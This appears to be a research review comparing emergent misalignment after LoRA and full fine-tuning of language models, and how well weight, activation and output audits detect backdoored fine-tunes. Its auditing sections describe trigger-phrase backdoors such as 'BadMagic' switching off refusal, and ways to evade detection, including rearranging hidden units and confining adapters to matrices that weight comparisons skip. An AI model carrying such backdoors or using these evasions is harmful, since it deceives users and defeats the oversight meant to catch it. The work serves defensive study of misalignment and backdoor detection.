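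The hypothesis builds on the idea that small adapters select behaviours the frozen model can already produce. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers had identified a trait in GPT-4o that an adapter might select, a "misaligned persona" feature that existed before the tuning. Adjusting the feature's strength could make the model more or less misaligned. A reader of the open-problems post had also predicted that a higher rank would make a model more likely to learn the specific task and less likely to learn "do bad things" in general.

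If Cundy is right, misalignment should be highest at intermediate ranks, because an adapter with a very low rank can't learn the task at all and one with a very high rank has enough capacity to learn the narrow skill. Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised for programming, at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds for each. The model's error on unseen examples of insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose. Average misalignment started low, peaked at a rank of about 50, and then fell.

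The result fits the prediction but is weak evidence. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, one asking for the model's wish and the other about making money quickly. Other questions showed different patterns or hardly any misalignment. Models that learned the task better also answered more often in code, which the judge tended to rate as incoherent, so some of the fall at high ranks could come from the scoring. Runs above rank 192 also used weights compressed to four bits, so they differed from the other runs in more than rank.

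Misalignment was still statistically significant at high ranks, although it should have disappeared if the constraint were the only cause. Cundy didn't have enough computer memory for full fine-tuning, so the experiment couldn't compare LoRA with an unconstrained method.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) made that comparison in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They trained both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code from the original study. As a control, they trained the same models on secure answers to the same requests. The LoRA adapters had rank 32 and covered all the linear layers. Training with either method took one pass through the data, in 750 steps.

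The table gives the share of answers that were misaligned, pooled over four seeds. Each figure comes from 3,200 answers to the eight original questions.

| Starting model | Method | After insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | LoRA | 3.41% | 0.09% |
| Instruction-tuned | Full fine-tuning | 0.34% | 0.19% |
| Raw pretrained | LoRA | 1.84% | 0.44% |
| Raw pretrained | Full fine-tuning | 0.06% | 0.09% |

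After full fine-tuning, insecure code led to about as few misaligned answers as secure code did. LoRA and full fine-tuning differed in the same way on the raw pretrained model, so the effect doesn't depend on instruction tuning. The two methods originally ran on different hardware and software, but the gap remained when LoRA used the same training program and learning rate as full fine-tuning (3.50% for LoRA and 0.12% for full fine-tuning, with one seed).

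The tenfold difference arises partly because the fully tuned model often answered in code, and the scoring could count only prose answers as misaligned. With the main settings and one seed, 702 of its 800 answers were in code, although none of the eight questions mentioned programming. At half the learning rate, it gave 429 coherent prose answers, of which about 1.6% were misaligned, compared with 6.1% of LoRA's coherent prose answers. On this fairer comparison, LoRA's rate is nearly four times that of full fine-tuning. At the lower learning rate, full fine-tuning on insecure code also produced slightly more misaligned answers than full fine-tuning on secure code (7 in 800 compared with 1).

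Drake and Eberstadt then varied LoRA's rank on the instruction-tuned model.

| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose answers only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

Misalignment fell as the rank rose, by either count. The models also tended to write more insecure code at higher ranks, though the increase was uneven. This supports Cundy's idea that a less constrained model learns more of the narrow skill and relies less on the general trait. But Cundy found little misalignment at the lowest ranks and the most near rank 50, while Drake and Eberstadt found the most at rank 1 and little at rank 64.

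### The size and direction of the change

Full fine-tuning changed the model's activations more than LoRA did, even though it caused less misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt measured the length of the average shift in a group of late layers, which was about 154 after full fine-tuning and 88 after rank-1 LoRA.

To measure the direction of the shift, the researchers averaged the activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned answers. The result is a vector that they call the persona direction. A shift's movement along this direction is its length multiplied by its cosine similarity to the direction:

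movement along the persona direction = length of shift × cosine

| | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of shift | 88 | 154 |
| Cosine with persona direction | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Movement along persona direction | +15.1 | −16.1 |
| Misaligned answers | 10.4% | 0.1% |

LoRA moved the model towards the persona direction, and full fine-tuning moved it away. Only about 3% of the squared length of LoRA's movement lay along this direction, and about 1% for full fine-tuning (the squared cosine in each case). A measure of total distance therefore consists almost entirely of changes that don't distinguish misaligned answers from aligned ones.

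Results from the same model also show that moving back towards pretrained behaviour isn't always what makes a model harmful. Giordani attributes emergent misalignment to tuning eroding the model's earlier alignment. Drake and Eberstadt tested this using the direction between the raw pretrained and instruction-tuned models. All the tuned versions of the instruction-tuned model moved back towards the raw model, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80, whether trained on secure or insecure code. Full fine-tuning moved about twice as far back as LoRA did and caused far less misalignment. Much of this movement was to be expected, because the training text didn't use the model's usual chat format. Drake and Eberstadt don't claim that the result rules out erosion in other models.

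The opposite signs in the table depend on the text used for the measurement. The researchers estimated the persona direction from answers by LoRA models trained on insecure code, then measured the shifts on those same answers. On a separate set of ordinary answers, LoRA also moved the instruction-tuned model slightly away from the persona direction, with cosines from −0.03 at rank 1 to −0.08 at rank 64. Full fine-tuning still moved it furthest away, at −0.21. The order of the methods therefore seems more reliable than the claim that they move the model in opposite directions. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model away from the persona direction by about as much, so this movement isn't specific to insecure code.

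Other experiments show that the direction is one cause of misalignment in some models. Adding it to the activations of the raw pretrained model, or of a model tuned on secure code, produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time on average, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing a similar direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut its misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. But adding the insecure-code direction to the original instruction-tuned model produced no misaligned answers in 800 attempts, so the direction's effect depends on the rest of the model.

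The size of a change can still be informative when the training method stays the same. Costa and Vicente asked models to answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different characters, before and after tuning. In each of four model families, the KL divergence between the original and tuned answers was 3.0 to 5.2 times larger after tuning on insecure code, the more harmful dataset, than after tuning on secure code. Within a family, both versions used the same training method and settings. Drake and Eberstadt's results suggest that the size of a change in activations is a much poorer guide when comparing different methods.

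### Did full fine-tuning avoid misalignment because its update was large?

Full fine-tuning might have learned the narrow skill only because it could move the weights a long way. If so, forcing it to stay close to the original weights should make it rely on the general trait, as LoRA seems to. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by adding a penalty on weight distance to the training loss:

task loss + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

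Here θ₀ is the original set of weights, θ is the current set, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

| λ | Misaligned answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% | 0.0% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0.0% | 99% |

Misalignment stayed far below LoRA's level. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the update's structure matters and its size does not. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the penalty also stopped the model from learning to write insecure code. A model can fail to learn that task without acquiring either the narrow skill or the general trait. A better test would shrink the update while keeping task performance the same. The researchers also used only one seed and didn't repeat the test with secure code, so we can't tell whether the small rise from 0.12% to 1.12% means anything.

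### Task distance and capacity

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation combines two variables. One is the capacity of the training method, and the other is how far the training task lies from broadly misaligned behaviour inside the model. They propose two routes to emergent misalignment:

- When the task is far from misaligned behaviour, as insecure code seems to be for this Qwen model, a method with enough capacity builds the narrow skill. A method with little capacity strengthens the misaligned persona because that is an easier way to reduce the training error.
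- When the task is close to misaligned behaviour, as bad medical advice seems to be, learning the task itself leads to broad misalignment. Extra capacity then gives little protection.

They supported the first route by measuring how the training error changed when they pushed the starting model's activations along the persona direction. On insecure code, the slope was −0.52, so moving towards the persona reduced the error. A random direction had almost no effect. In the fully tuned model, the slope had shrunk to about −0.004, which fits the idea that the model no longer needed the persona to do the task. However, the slope for secure code was −0.37, even though training on secure code caused almost no misalignment. A direction can therefore help with a task even when training on that task doesn't make the model broadly harmful.

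For the second route, they measured the slope in models fully fine-tuned on four datasets. They also had another model rate how openly harmful each dataset was.

| Training data | Rated harmfulness | Size of persona slope | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
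| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The slope puts the four datasets in the right order, while the harmfulness rating does not. With only four datasets, a measure unrelated to misalignment would produce the right order one time in 24. The researchers also measured these slopes after training, so the slopes don't show that anyone could have predicted the outcome. Drake and Eberstadt describe the result as tentative.

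The main weakness of the account is that nobody has a good independent measure of task distance. GPT-4o becomes misaligned when trained on insecure code, which looks like a counterexample if OpenAI's service does change all the weights. Drake and Eberstadt reply that insecure code may be closer to misaligned behaviour in GPT-4o than in Qwen. OpenAI's experiments give this idea a little support, because misaligning GPT-4o took about 75% incorrect training data for code and only 25% for health advice. But these figures are all for GPT-4o, so they can't show whether the distance is different in Qwen. If we can infer the distance only from whether a model became misaligned, the account can fit almost any result.

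The account also matters in practice, because trying to block the persona direction during training can reduce misalignment in one setup and increase it in another. With rank-32 LoRA on insecure code, removing the direction cut misalignment from about 5% to between 0.8% and 1.6% across three seeds. With full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, pushing the model away from the direction raised misalignment from 19% to 28%, and from 24% to 50% in the seven-billion-parameter model. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated by strengthening the persona, and the effect remained once they stopped pushing.

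For insecure code, changing the training prompts worked better than changing the method. When Drake and Eberstadt presented the code as a security exercise that the user had requested, rank-32 LoRA with the same number of parameters as before produced no misaligned answers in any of three seeds. The model also wrote less insecure code when tested without the new prompt (about 10% instead of 27%), so part of the benefit may come from learning less of the unwanted skill.

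### Where the rank effect disappears

LoRA's disadvantage largely disappeared when the training data was openly harmful. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model with one seed.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Earlier research showed that full fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced it in models of up to 14 billion parameters using narrowly harmful advice. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), did the same with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B. Harmful behaviour can therefore spread without a limit on trained parameters. Neither result shows whether LoRA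 would have spread it more or less than full fine-tuning on insecure code.

Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to learn than a narrow solution because it reaches a lower training error and is more stable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some support for this. They tried different learning schedules to steer one narrow fine-tuning task towards a less harmful solution, but none of the strong runs had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training error. If Soligo and colleagues are right, a model may learn the general trait even when it has enough capacity for the narrow skill.

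Model size also matters. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the test of different ranks on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment after training on insecure code stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at low ranks. The smaller models can become misaligned, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced a rate of 24% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Gemma-2-27B, from another family, learned to write more insecure code, but its misalignment rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, a borderline increase.

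The results also vary widely between runs. Five rank-32 LoRA runs on the instruction-tuned model that differed only in random seed had misalignment rates of 4.75%, 5.12%, 5.50%, 2.88% and 0.12%. The last run showed no more misalignment than its secure-code control. Drake and Eberstadt trained one model at each rank, so the low rate at rank 64 could partly be due to the seed.

### Rank or training progress?

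Rank also affects how well a model learns the training data in a fixed number of steps. Drake and Eberstadt therefore trained adapters of ranks 1 and 64 at three learning rates. They predicted that rank 1 would cause more misalignment than rank 64 at every learning rate, but the prediction failed at the lowest learning rate, where the rank-1 adapter learned almost nothing. The table lists the six runs in order of final training error.

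| Rank | Learning rate | Final training error | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Among prose answers, misalignment rises and then falls as training error decreases. Every rank-64 run reached a lower error than every rank-1 run, so progress on the task could explain the whole pattern without any separate effect of rank. It could also reconcile these results with Cundy's if Cundy's lowest-rank adapters had learned too little to become misaligned, which would put them at the start of the same curve. Drake and Eberstadt, however, interpret their results as the combined effect of rank and learning rate.

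Training progress doesn't as easily explain the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning with the main settings ended with an error of 0.202, close to that of the most misaligned rank-1 run, yet only one of its 800 answers was misaligned. At a lower learning rate, its error was 0.159, close to that of the first rank-64 run in the table, and it gave six misaligned answers. Only 196 of its answers were coherent prose, so at most 3.1% of the coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 8.1% for the rank-64 run. Checkpoints from a full fine-tuning run also showed no early period of high misalignment. These comparisons suggest a real difference between the methods, but they involve one seed and very few misaligned answers.

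Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment increases with training progress, at least over the range they studied. They trained 12 open models on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA. Only two, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters), became consistently misaligned across both seeds. Misalignment appeared after the models had learned most of the task. On average, they had learned 93% of it by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. One DeepSeek run reached 93% by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment.

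This conflicts with the simplest version of Cundy's hypothesis. If a small adapter can learn the task only by strengthening a harmful trait, the trait should appear while the model is learning the task. In these large models, the same adapter had room to learn most of the task before the trait appeared. Perhaps the model learned the narrow skill first, and the general trait then helped remove the remaining error. Schreiber and Goldstein's runs might cover only the rising part of the curve in the table, before it falls. Because they tested only one rank, their results can't show whether a higher rank would have delayed or prevented the misalignment.

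### Does rank matter for openly harmful advice?

When the training data is openly harmful advice, LoRA rank seems to have little effect on how far the behaviour spreads. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five instruction-tuned models to give dangerous advice about either medicine or extreme sports. They measured how often the models gave dangerous advice on other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. They used full fine-tuning and LoRA at eight ranks from 1 to 256, and varied the learning rate over six orders of magnitude.

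Their method compares how far the behaviour spread with how well the model learned it. They first convert each rate to a probit, the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the curve below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. They then fit a straight line:

probit(rate on a new subject) = a + b × probit(rate on the trained subject)

The slope b measures how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. When the researchers trained models on medical advice and tested them on home repairs, a single line accounted for 97% of the variation across all models and settings. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slopes for LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13 on any subject. Even a difference of 0.13 has little effect. If two lines with slopes of 0.70 and 0.83 both pass through the point where each rate is 50%, they predict that 82% and 86% of answers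 on the new subject will be dangerous when 90% of answers on the trained subject are.

The choice of layers mattered more. The researchers also trained only three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. For dangerous medical advice spreading to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. If both lines passed through 50% on both subjects, a 90% rate on the trained subject would correspond to 79% on the new one for the first three layers and 68% for the last three. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, for medical advice spreading to extreme sports, the slope was 1.15 for the first three layers, 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for the last three. Freezing most of the model can therefore make harmful behaviour spread more or less readily, depending on which layers remain trainable. The choice of layers made little difference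 when the researchers trained models to flatter users and agree with them too readily, because that behaviour spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

These results don't directly contradict Drake and Eberstadt's. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on openly harmful advice, and for such data the distance-and-capacity account also predicts misalignment under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Their detailed comparison of the two methods used a 14-billion-parameter model, a size at which Drake and Eberstadt found no effect of rank when training on insecure code either. The two teams also measured different kinds of spread. A model that gives dangerous cooking advice after learning to give dangerous medical advice has generalised much less than one that expresses hostility to humans after learning to write insecure code.

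The findings do conflict if they are read as general claims about LoRA. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the more of the trained behaviour a model learns, the further that behaviour spreads, whatever the rank. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, higher ranks mostly led to more of the trained behaviour but less spread.

### An experiment that could decide

To separate these explanations, researchers could train one large model on both insecure code and bad medical advice, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. They would try several learning rates for each method and save checkpoints throughout training. They would then compare models that had the same error on unseen examples and wrote insecure code, or gave bad medical advice, equally often. They would also need to keep the scaling of the updates comparable, since existing comparisons often change the scaling along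 with the rank. For example, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) sets α to 256 for a single rank-1 adapter and to 64 for rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

If low-rank models were still more misaligned when all the models performed equally well on insecure code, the limit on parameters would be the likely cause. If all the models followed the same curve of misalignment against performance, rank would matter only by affecting how much a model learned. A difference on insecure code but not on medical advice would support Drake and Eberstadt's account. The evaluation would have to score enough prose answers from every model, so that a method couldn't appear safe just because its models replied in code.

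Five seeds per condition would be a reasonable minimum, since one of Drake and Eberstadt's five LoRA runs failed to show the effect. Drake and Eberstadt propose testing a family such as Llama-3 next. Llama-3 may need even more seeds, because Schreiber and Goldstein found significant misalignment in Llama-3.1-70B with only one of two seeds. Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, so it would give a clearer result, but full fine-tuning of a model that large would cost far more.

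## Are parameter-efficient changes easier to audit?

Parameter-efficient tuning makes a change easier to locate, but not reliably easier to understand. An auditor who has an adapter file knows exactly which numbers training produced, but still has to work out how they affect the model's answers. In one experiment, a reviewer that worked from a summary of the weight changes spotted most of the backdoors in full fine-tunes and none of those in LoRA adapters.

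### Where a change is and what it does

Anyone with the weights of both the starting model and a fully fine-tuned version can subtract one from the other to get the whole update. An adapter makes this subtraction unnecessary because it already contains the update separately. As long as the adapter runs on the base model its supplier names, an auditor also knows that every weight outside it stayed the same.

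Low-rank updates are easier to audit mainly because they have fewer parts to inspect. A rank-r update consists of r pieces, each with an input direction a and an output direction b. For an input x, each piece adds (a·x)b to the matrix's output, apart from a scaling constant. A model with 32 layers and seven adapted matrices in each has 32 × 7 = 224 pieces at rank 1 and 1,792 at rank 8. Full fine-tuning can produce up to 4,096 pieces in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, or 917,504 if all 224 matrices are that size.

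Even a low-rank adapter can give an auditor a lot of data to examine. The model card for *LoRAcle*, a tool that interprets adapters for a 30-billion-parameter coding model, describes an input of 5,376 direction vectors (16 ranks × 48 layers × 7 matrices). Each vector has 2,048 numbers, for a total of about 11 million.

The pieces stored in an adapter file aren't unique either. For example, a rank-2 adapter might have one input direction that responds to medical questions and another that responds to questions about doses. A second adapter could store the sum and difference of these directions instead, with its output directions adjusted so that it has exactly the same effect. An auditor who labels each stored direction might therefore be labelling an arbitrary result of training. Singular value decomposition gives a standard set of directions, but they won't necessarily match concepts a person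 would recognise. This problem mostly disappears at rank 1, because there is only one piece per matrix and only its scale and sign can vary.

### Reading a rank-1 adapter

The most favourable evidence comes from Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. They trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, once with a rank-1 adapter on every attention and feed-forward matrix and once with full fine-tuning. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model but recovered most of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

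| Benchmark | Starting model | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapter had 448 pieces, seven for each of the model's 64 layers. Each piece produces a single number, a·x, for every token the model processes. Ward and colleagues collected the passages that produced the strongest values for each piece. They asked another language model to describe in ten words or fewer what the passages had in common, and to judge whether the piece had one clear meaning. One piece responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before checking their work. Another responded to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules.

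Only 22% of the pieces had one clear meaning. The share was about the same for individual neurons in the feed-forward layers of the untuned model, so the adapter was roughly as readable as an ordinary part of the network. To get clearer results, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few features chosen from a larger set. About 62% of its features had a clear meaning, but there were roughly 2,000 of them, more than four times the number of pieces in the adapter.

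These descriptions cover what each piece responds to, not how it affects the output. Ward and colleagues tested these effects by strengthening individual directions while the model wrote, but the results were inconclusive. The directions had little noticeable effect until they were raised to more than 50 times their normal strength, when the model tended to backtrack and write "Wait". Removing pieces was more informative. Without the feed-forward pieces, the model did worse than the starting model on one of the three benchmarks, while removing the attention pieces did less damage. This shows which parts of the adapter matter most but doesn't explain how they work.

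The study also didn't apply the same analysis to the fully fine-tuned model, so its finding that a rank-1 adapter is partly readable doesn't show that full fine-tuning would have been harder to read.

### Using the weight change to catch triggered requests

An auditor can sometimes use a direction without naming what it means. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan) monitors the model's activations along the strongest output directions of the weight update. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes it, the monitor first records the range of values that harmless prompts produce along each direction, then flags any request that falls outside that range. On a set of LoRA backdoors and on models with poisoned reinforcement learning, the monitor stopped up to 100% of triggered requests while flagging fewer than 1% of harmless ones.

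Those are the best results, not the average. They also describe how well the monitor catches individual requests. They don't show whether an auditor could find the backdoor before anyone used it, because the monitor can flag a trigger only when someone sends it. Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on their own full fine-tunes as well as on LoRA models, so it doesn't depend on the update having a low rank.

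### The same backdoor in full fine-tunes and adapters

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested whether a language model could find a backdoor without running the suspect model. The starting model was Gemma 3 270M, a small instruction-tuned model that Bulut had trained further on clean code. The backdoored versions wrote normal code for web requests unless the prompt contained a trigger phrase, such as "This is for the Beech trial." When it did, their code contacted a host ending in "invalid" instead of the user's chosen host, which ended in "test".

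A script turned each weight update into a one-page summary with two tables. The first covers all the layers. For every matrix that adds to the model's running vector for a token, the script finds the words that best match the 16 strongest output directions of the change. The table also includes some individual feed-forward neurons. The second table covers only the feed-forward part of the last layer and lists the words that the update favours at each of 115 tokens from example answers. In a backdoored full fine-tune, for example, a row might show that the update favours "invalid" where the model is about to write "test".

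GPT-6 Astra reviewed each page along with a short statement of what the tuning was supposed to change. For comparison, it also reviewed a summary of the models' outputs. The script made this summary by running the starting and tuned models on six ordinary tasks, none of which contained the trigger, and listing the words that tuning had made at least twice as likely.

| What the reviewer saw | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored LoRA adapters flagged |
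|---|---|---|
| Summary of weight changes | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 |
| Summary of output changes | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 |

The reviewer also flagged 7 of 320 clean full fine-tunes (2.2%) and none of 48 clean adapters when inspecting the weights. That false-alarm rate would be a problem if backdoors were rare. If one update in 1,000 had a backdoor and the same rates applied, only about one in 27 flagged updates would have one.

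All the adapters in the results had learned the backdoor, following it on at least 95% of triggered prompts, the minimum for inclusion. The weight summary failed partly because the adapters changed only attention matrices. The last feed-forward layer was identical to the starting model's, so the second table was empty. Bulut therefore says that the result doesn't rule out reading adapters from their weights. Adapters on every matrix would at least have produced entries in the second table.

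The empty table may be only part of the explanation. In three full fine-tunes from the development stage, the 16 strongest directions covered only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to a typical layer's feed-forward output matrix. A rank-8 update has only eight directions, so the first table fully covered the adapters' changes to the attention output matrices. But this complete list was not enough to reveal the behaviour. A form of "invalid" appeared on only 7 of the 48 adapter pages, and the reviewer flagged none of those.

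One possible reason is that later layers transform attention's output, so a direction in the middle of the network may not resemble the word it eventually produces. Changes to the query and key matrices are even harder to interpret this way, because they alter which tokens the model attends to and don't correspond directly to any output word.

The adapters may also have changed ordinary outputs less than full fine-tuning did. A simple script that applied a fixed threshold to the output comparison caught 39 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes but only 25 of 48 adapters. The threshold may suit full fine-tunes better. But if adapters do change ordinary answers less, the similarity to the original model that helps preserve its abilities could also make a hidden behaviour harder to find.

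### Knowing what changed and knowing whether it is harmful

An auditor also has to decide whether the user wanted a given change. When Bulut's statement of purpose explicitly allowed the redirect to "invalid", the reviewer flagged only one of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes. The weights were the same as before, so the difference in verdicts came from information outside the model.

An earlier pilot by Bulut showed a related difficulty. A language model that could write its own analysis code compared pairs of full fine-tunes, one backdoored and one clean, and picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17. It often found the changed output but didn't call it a backdoor because it hadn't found the trigger. Judging models one at a time is the more realistic task, because an auditor rarely has a clean version of the same fine-tune.

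Success also depended on the kind of backdoor. Among full fine-tunes, the reviewer found 14 of 16 redirects to a new kind of host, but only 6 of 15 backdoors that added a request. It found none of the 12 that changed a single character in the host's name. Bulut couldn't show that the language model did better than a short rule-based script reading the same page. The script also caught 40 of the 47 main backdoors, though with more false alarms. Much of the success therefore came from a summary designed with this kind of backdoor in mind.

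### Comparing activations and outputs

Other tools compare the two models' activations or outputs. They need access to the starting model, but they work whatever the size or rank of the update. In principle, auditors can also use them on prefixes and soft prompts, which a weight comparison would miss because they leave the model's weights unchanged.

The Activation Difference Lens runs the original and tuned models on ordinary text unrelated to the tuning. It averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens and converts the result into a ranked list of words. If a model was tuned to talk about whales, "whale" may rank near the top even though the text never mentions them. Diff Mining, published in August 2026, uses only the models' outputs. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, it finds the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then ranks all tokens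 by how often they appear in these lists.

*Activation Oracles* describes a more flexible approach, which trains a language model to answer questions about activations. The trained model was given the difference between the activations of models with emergent misalignment and those of the starting model. It identified the misaligned models' distinctive behaviour as well as specialised tools did, even though its training hadn't included differences between models.

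Petrowitsch and colleagues tested weight, activation and output comparisons on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They measured how high each method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in a list of 72,558 words. One model brought up whales whenever the prompt contained a trigger. They also made three versions of the whale model designed to evade detection.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on normal prompts | Hidden units rearranged | LoRA on input-reading matrices only |
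|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison, best version | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation Difference Lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

A rank of 1 means a whale-related word came first. The best weight comparison corrects for the average effect of later layers on each direction, which Bulut's summary doesn't do.

The last column shows how a supplier could use an adapter to avoid a weight-based audit. The comparison examines only matrices that write to the model's running vector, so it has no update to examine if the adapter changes only matrices that read from that vector. The backdoor still worked on at least 95% of triggered prompts. Like Bulut's adapters, this one went undetected because of its location in the model, and a tool that covered every matrix might do better.

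The third version rearranges a layer's hidden units, along with the weights that connect to them, which leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same but makes the weight difference look like noise. An ordinary adapter can't hide a change this way, because rearranging thousands of units requires an update of very high rank, and a rank-8 adapter can rearrange only a handful. Low rank therefore helps an auditor who trusts the base model, although it blocks only one kind of evasion.

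No method resisted all three attacks. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend combining a weight-based tool with one that examines activations or outputs.

### One backdoor trained in two ways

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one of their backdoors with rank-8 LoRA and, separately, with full fine-tuning. The word "BadMagic" in a prompt made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. No single word names this behaviour, so they looked for words associated with refusal, such as "illegal" and "sorry". They also trained harmless control models on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but paired every harmful request with a refusal.

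| Method | LoRA: backdoor | LoRA: control | Full: backdoor | Full: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison, basic version | 14 | 82 | 11 | 63 |
| Weight comparison, best version | 1 | 2 | 7 | 44 |
| Activation Difference Lens | 6,568 | 1,416 | 1,540 | 674 |
| Diff Mining | 16,100 | 714 | 895 | 5 |

The table gives the rank of the highest refusal-related word. The best weight comparison gave almost the same result for the LoRA backdoor and its control, so it had detected that the tuning involved refusal, not that a trigger switched refusal off. Without the control, this comparison would have seemed to work better on LoRA than on full fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no method separates the LoRA backdoor from its control. The basic weight comparison does show a gap between the two, about as large as the one for full fine-tuning, but with one model per condition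 it could be noise.

The activation and output comparisons did worse on the LoRA backdoor than on the fully fine-tuned one. In both cases, they ranked refusal words higher for the harmless control than for the backdoored model. An auditor who relied on these rankings could have suspected the wrong model.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning method, because the learning rates, the number of passes through the data and the strength of the backdoor also differed. The fully fine-tuned model complied with 95% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and none when it was absent, while the LoRA model complied with 73% and 5%. A weaker backdoor might be harder to detect whichever method produced it.

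Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger itself, using the input directions of the weight changes. For both LoRA and full fine-tuning, "BadMagic" ranked first among all possible words. It also ranked first in both control models, where it had no effect. The method finds words that the model learned to detect in training, so an auditor still has to test each candidate in prompts to see whether the answers change.

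### Are the test models too easy to read?

Many of these experiments use models tuned for one narrow purpose, which may make the tools look better than they would on a commercial fine-tune with many kinds of training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues built models in which between 20% and 50% of the training examples carried the backdoor. They point out that a real attacker might poison a far smaller share, in which case the strongest directions in the update would mostly reflect legitimate training.

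Bulut's results support this concern. The number of poisoned examples was always 200, but the amount of ordinary data varied.

| Total training examples | Share poisoned | Backdoored models flagged from weights |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 22% | 15 of 16 |
| 1,800 | 11% | 14 of 15 |
| 5,400 | 4% | 11 of 16 |

All these models had learned the backdoor well, but adding ordinary data still made it harder to find. Bulut didn't test shares below 4%, which an attacker might prefer.

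In theory, low rank might make a backdoor easier to find. An auditor can examine all eight directions of a rank-8 update, whereas a weak backdoor among thousands of directions might fall below the cut-off for inspection. But training could combine the backdoor with legitimate behaviour in the same direction, and examining every direction would then not reveal it.

### Training models to describe an update

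Some researchers train a language model to describe an update in words instead of interpreting the directions themselves. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their version Diff Interpretation Tuning. They made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which made a model show enthusiasm for a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a secret code.

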